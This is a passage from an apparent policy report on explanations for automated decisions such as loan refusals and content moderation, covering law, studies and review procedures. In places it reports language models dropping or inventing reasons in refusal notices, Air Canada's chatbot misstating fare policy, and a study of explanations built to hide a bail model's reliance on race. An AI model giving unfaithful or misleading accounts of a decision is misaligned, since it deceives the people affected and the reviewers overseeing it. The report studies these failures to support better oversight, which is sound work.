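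A language model can turn a table of reasons into readable English, or translate it into Polish. It can also drop a reason that makes the paragraph awkward, or add one that refusal letters usually contain. The generated text about the borrower with a 94% predicted risk, described earlier, had both kinds of error.

Giving a model the right content reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Arunkumar V gave three small models the smallest change that would reverse each refusal and asked them to explain the decision. By the study's rough measure, the models' advice worked as written in only 30% to 69% of explanations. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will pass on a correct answer intact.

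Length limits can also lead models to leave out reasons. In the same study, asking small models to address the applicant instead of writing a short note for an audit log made almost no difference while they still had to keep to two to four sentences. Removing the limit raised by 10 to 25 percentage points the share of explanations that cited enough to reverse the decision. A deployer should therefore shorten apologies and marketing before it shortens the reasons.

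It is safest for ordinary code to insert the decision, reasons, figures and sources as fixed text, and for the model to write only the sentences around them. If the model has to write the whole notice, a program can check that every figure and name matches the record. A second model can list the reasons given in the draft so they can be compared with the tested reasons, provided the deployer has tried that model on drafts with known errors.

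### How readers respond to explanations

Asking readers whether a notice sounds satisfactory is a poor way to test it. The classic evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason (being in a rush), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

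| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but had no effect when the favour was larger. Somebody refused a loan has more at stake than somebody asked to wait for five pages of copying, so she may read the reason more critically. The groups were also small, and agreeing to a request is different from believing an explanation.

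Eiband and colleagues made a similar comparison with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into three groups, all of which used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanation, one got an empty explanation and one got a real explanation. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

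Misleading explanations are more dangerous than empty ones. In *"How Do I Fool You?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then showed explanations of it to people with a background in law and criminal justice. One explanation revealed the use of race and gender. Another closely reproduced the model's decisions but cited acceptable factors correlated with race and gender, such as earlier failures to appear in court. People were almost ten times as likely to trust the model when they saw the second explanation. Their expertise gave them little protection because they were judging sensibly from what they had been told.

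Consumers also rarely have another notice to compare theirs with. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Binns and colleagues tested several styles of explanation for automated decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. The style affected people's judgments of a decision's fairness mainly when each person saw more than one style. A refused applicant may therefore not realize how little a generic notice tells her.

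A better test would measure what readers can do with the notice. A lender could give volunteers a notice and a matching credit file that contains a planted error, then count how many find the error and name the right company to contact. If most volunteers find the error with one version of the notice and few find it with another, the lender has a reason to prefer the first version, regardless of how much anyone trusts it.

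### Billions of statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires businesses to give reasons on a huge scale. Under Article 17, hosting services, such as social networks and online marketplaces, must give users a statement of reasons when they remove a user's content or restrict an account. According to Brandes, the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and why it applies, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also file these statements, without personal data, in a public database.

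The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms in 180 days, or roughly 245 a second. Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions behind them as fully automated. The violation they reported most often was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

That phrase is the platforms' equivalent of "internal policy". *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) estimated that over 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms and not on a law. That is fine if the statement identifies the term. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews research which found that the free-text explanations were often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026)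 cites work showing that platforms formally comply but leave out many optional details.

The form's design may be part of the problem. Platforms choose one of 17 categories, and Ranucci and colleagues point out that "other violation" has its own sub-labels for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. Any post that breaks a specific rule in the platform's terms also breaks the terms, so both labels apply, and the platform has no guidance on which to choose. A lender's list of reasons has the same weakness if it includes "did not meet our criteria". The law requires statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark.

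Outsiders can't easily tell whether a statement is accurate, because the database leaves out the removed post. They can, however, compare the database with the platforms' own summary reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) says that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in those reports but none in the database. Either at least one of the two accounts was wrong, or the platforms used different definitions in each. The 43% figure therefore depends on how each platform labels its decisions.

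In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the summary reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the next six months, when the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements. All eight still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave information in their statements that conflicted with their summary reports. Standard forms make statements easier to compare, but a platform can fill in every box without giving the real reason for its decision.

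According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), users appealed these decisions 165 million times through the platforms' own systems in two years, and 30% of the appeals led to a reversal. The error rate for all decisions may be different, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the stated reason was unfaithful, since a platform can accurately name the rule it applied and still have applied it wrongly.

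## Handling a challenge when no human reviewed the decision

When a consumer challenges a solely automated decision, the employee who opens the complaint is the first person to look at the case. She may have only the refusal letter, the score and the complaint. If the letter gives the wrong reason, she starts with the same mistaken belief as the consumer.

### How a false reason misleads the reviewer

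Suppose the woman who applied for £8,000 received the letter that gave her debts as the reason for the refusal, although she lost only 12 points for them and 90 for a stranger's default. She sends bank statements to show that she can afford the repayments. The reviewer compares her debts with her income, agrees that they are rather high and upholds the refusal.

Both of them worked carefully on a question worth 12 points, but neither checked the default, because the letter didn't mention it. The lender's file now shows that a trained employee looked at the case and agreed with the software, so the refusal looks better supported than before.

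Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the student researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, argues that a person invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of the decision, investigate what may be wrong with them and raise an objection that matters. A person who is given a false reason cannot identify the real grounds, so she cannot go on to investigate them or object to them.

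### From complaint to new decision

A deployer can avoid most of this by treating the letter as one more thing to check:

1. *Receive the challenge.* Ask what the consumer disputes and why, accept new evidence, and pause the effects of the decision if possible.
2. *Correct the data.* Check every input that counted against her, including any that the letter left out.
3. *Rerun the decision* on the corrected data, using the saved records and the original version of the system.
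4. *Review the primary evidence*, such as payslips, statements and the credit file itself.
5. *Decide afresh.* The reviewer should be free to reach either result.
6. *Give new reasons* for the new decision.

The second step often depends on who has to prove what. The applicant can't easily prove that she never had a contract with a phone company. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft accepted the consumer's word if the deployer got the data from someone else and had no documents to support the data. October's interim version would also have given deployers 15 days to list every third party that held data the deployers didn't hold themselves. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and a duty to name only the direct supplier.

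The rerun settles this case because she passes without the default. But a rerun only repeats the system's method with better data, which doesn't help if the system never considered something important. In one of the draft's examples, a property company's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations of her rental agreement. The records are accurate but don't show that investigators cleared her of some of the violations. Running the software again would give the same answer, so a person has to read the evidence she sends.

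### New reasons for a new decision

Suppose the applicant still falls short after the correction, and the reviewer finds that her job ends in April. The reviewer refuses the loan for that reason. An honest letter might read:

> On 3 March our software refused your application, mainly because your credit file listed a debt that was not yours. We have removed that debt from our records. On 20 March I reviewed your application myself. I have refused it because your employment contract ends in April and the loan would run for three years.

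The easier reply would be a rationalisation: "We have reviewed our decision and confirm that we refused your application because your contract ends in April." The software never received the contract. The reviewer's reason may be sincere and sensible, but it explains her decision of 20 March and can't have caused the refusal on 3 March.

If the letter leaves out the original reason, the applicant won't ask the credit agency to remove the default. The lender also misses a sign that its data supplier is confusing people with similar names, an error that could affect other customers.

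The same applies when the reviewer agrees with the software. If she writes, "The default is yours, because the agency has sent us the signed contract," she is giving her own reason, based on evidence the software didn't have. The August draft would have required reasons specific to the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic" (ADMT is Colorado's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology).

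### What counts as a real review

A business can employ qualified reviewers who sign off on decisions without examining them. ProPublica reported in 2023, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

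The laws differ in how clearly they rule this out.

| Law | What the consumer can ask for | What the reviewer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | The Article doesn't specify; official guidelines expect a thorough look at all relevant data, including anything she adds | Only solely automated decisions with significant effects |
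| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Much the same | The Article doesn't specify | Only decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| California's regulations | An opt-out, unless the business offers an appeal to a person | Understand the output, consider what she sends, and have authority to change the decision | Smaller businesses and much financial data fall outside |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Human review and reconsideration | Have authority and training, consider primary evidence, and not default to the output | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

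California applies the same test for human involvement before and after a decision. If a person who meets the test is involved before the decision is made, the regulations do not cover that decision. Afterwards, an appeal to a person who meets the test can replace the opt-out.

The Colorado General Assembly's definition is the most useful one for a consumer who received a false explanation, because a reviewer who has to read the credit file may notice the default recorded there, whatever the letter said. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the rules ask for too much. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the system's output.

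The August draft added more conditions. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who worked under that person. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the deployer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The deployer also had to record the reviewer's identity, when the reviewer worked on the case, the evidence the reviewer had and the reasons for the decision. The adopted rules kept at least some of these conditions. Staney reports that deployers must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it.

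The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right considerably. The draft listed seven factors, including the harm to the consumer, whether it can be undone, the size of the business and the cost of the review. It put the burden of proof on the deployer. It also presumed a review to be reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, but a loan refusal might not qualify.

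The draft also allowed some superficial reviews. In its example of a shop's credit card, the reviewer confirms only that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was below the limit. That is enough if the score is right, but if it is low because a stranger's default was counted against the applicant, the software has still worked as intended and the reviewer would confirm the mistake. The draft told reviewers to consider the consumer's request when choosing the type of review, but an applicant who was told by letter that her debts were the reason for her refusal wouldn't know to mention the default.

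### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The experiment closest to lending comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so adding a person did not by itself remove the discrimination.

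Explanations don't reliably fix this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Even an explanation that reveals the mistake may not be enough. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, some of them plainly irrelevant, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than when the clinicians worked alone. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

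Reviewers do better when they have other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, most likely because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The study examined real decisions rather than an experiment with volunteers, and it supports Colorado's insistence on primary evidence.

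An explanation that is easy to check also helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. By analogy, a reviewer can check "an unpaid debt of £640 to Example Mobile, dated June 2025" in a few minutes, but "overall credit profile" gives her nothing to look up.

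The order of work may matter too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on the system, such as having them decide before seeing its advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, though people liked them less. A lender could likewise have the reviewer read the file and write down a provisional decision before opening the refusal letter.

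Most of these studies tested people who got advice while making a decision, not people handling a complaint about one. A complaint gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the software, which could make her more alert. But a complaint based on a false reason could also seriously mislead her.

### What regulators have punished

Two German cases show how authorities have treated bad explanations. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a customer's credit card application. According to the Enforcement Tracker database, the bank was Deutsche Kreditbank, and the customer had a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The authority's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner",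 according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

The second case is similar but larger. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection authority, announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* adds that the company answered the customers' questions with boilerplate.

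Both businesses were fined for giving too little explanation, rather than for giving a specific, convincing reason that turned out to be false. This is unsurprising, because an authority can recognise boilerplate by reading it but has to test the system to recognise a rationalisation. Customers with good credit also had an obvious reason to complain, whereas someone with rather high debts who is told that her debts are too high probably won't complain.

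This gives businesses an incentive to send false but specific letters, which may attract less attention than vague ones. But the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of what the business actually applied, and breaches of consumers' rights under the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In the United States, an applicant who receives a false reason for a credit refusal can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error if the creditor had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and corrects it promptly. A creditor that never tested its explanations would find it hard to show that it had such procedures.

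Colorado will rely entirely on its attorney general to enforce the law, and that enforcement is on hold because of xAI's lawsuit. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the law's first budget year and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Even without the lawsuit, that budget would not pay for many audits of scoring models.

### When the explanation comes from a chatbot

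After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website to trust. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

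The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement of policy rather than a false reason for a decision. The same argument could apply to false reasons if the consumer loses money by relying on them. If a lender's chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that she was refused because of her debts, and she pays a £150 fee to clear one of them early, she has a measurable loss. Her loss is much harder to prove if she merely gives up, even though it may be larger.

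### Agents on both sides

Consumers now use agents too. Suppose the applicant asks an AI assistant to apply for the loan, and the lender's agent, built on another company's model, reads her documents and refuses her. This may have happened because her assistant uploaded last year's payslip, because the lender's agent misread the correct payslip, or because the model's developer updated it that week.

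Whichever it was, the lender should have to explain the refusal, because it chose to let the agent decide and is the only party she can ask. An accurate answer would be, "We used a monthly income of £1,900, from a payslip dated May 2025 that your assistant sent us." She could then see that her assistant had sent an old payslip, and send the newer one. If the lender said only "The AI made an error," she would not know whose error it was.

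Who bears the cost is a separate question. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations text that countries can adopt, generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. Under that approach, the applicant is responsible to the lender for the wrong payslip, though she may have a claim against the assistant's provider. The lender is responsible to her for its agent's mistake and may have a claim against the developer, depending on their contract.

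In its 2026 guidance on AI agents, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly treats a business as responsible for its agent much as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in its 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they deploy agents.

Colorado's statute divides responsibility between developers and deployers only in discrimination cases, not when an explanation is false. In a discrimination case, a court allocates fault according to each company's share in the violation, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. A contract generally can't make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination.

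The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, won't help a refused borrower much either. It covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss.

An agent can also omit information when it relays an explanation to the consumer. If it shortens a careful refusal notice to "they think you're a credit risk", she won't learn about the default. Agents also make complaints easier to write, so a lender may receive many more of them, including some that dispute facts nobody has checked with the consumer. Colorado's draft let deployers verify that a request came from the consumer, which will matter more as agents send more requests. A ban on AI assistance in reviews means that people must do the extra work.

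### Should a person look first?

Some consumer advocates want a person to review certain decisions before they take effect. The best argument for this is that later review helps only people who ask for it. If a lender wrongly refuses 400 applicants because of mistaken identity and 40 of them complain, even a perfect appeals process does nothing for the other 360. False explanations make this worse by discouraging wrongly refused applicants from complaining. Later review may also come too late for a tenant who has lost her home.

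However, prior review costs more and delays everyone. The lender that sent 40,000 refusals last year would need about 13,300 hours, or roughly eight full-time employees, to spend 20 minutes on each. If it reviewed only complaints, and 5% of those applicants complained, it would need slightly more than one full-time employee to spend an hour on each complaint. Online platforms could not review every decision in advance. They reported about 1.6 billion fully automated decisions in 180 days, and spending a minute on each would occupy around 33,000 people full-time.

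Reliable figures for the cost of reviews are scarce. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

Prior review could also make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overruled a job test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. If reviewers mostly follow the software, as the professionals in Gaudeul's study did, the business pays for reviews that change few decisions. The consumer could even lose her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if the review persuades a court that the decision wasn't solely automated.

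Requiring prior review seems most sensible where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as ending a tenancy or closing someone's only bank account, and where the software is working with disputed or unusual data. For an ordinary loan refusal, a faithful notice and a prompt review are probably enough. For the cases in between, the August draft offered the less demanding option of suspending the decision, where possible, until the reviewer had finished.
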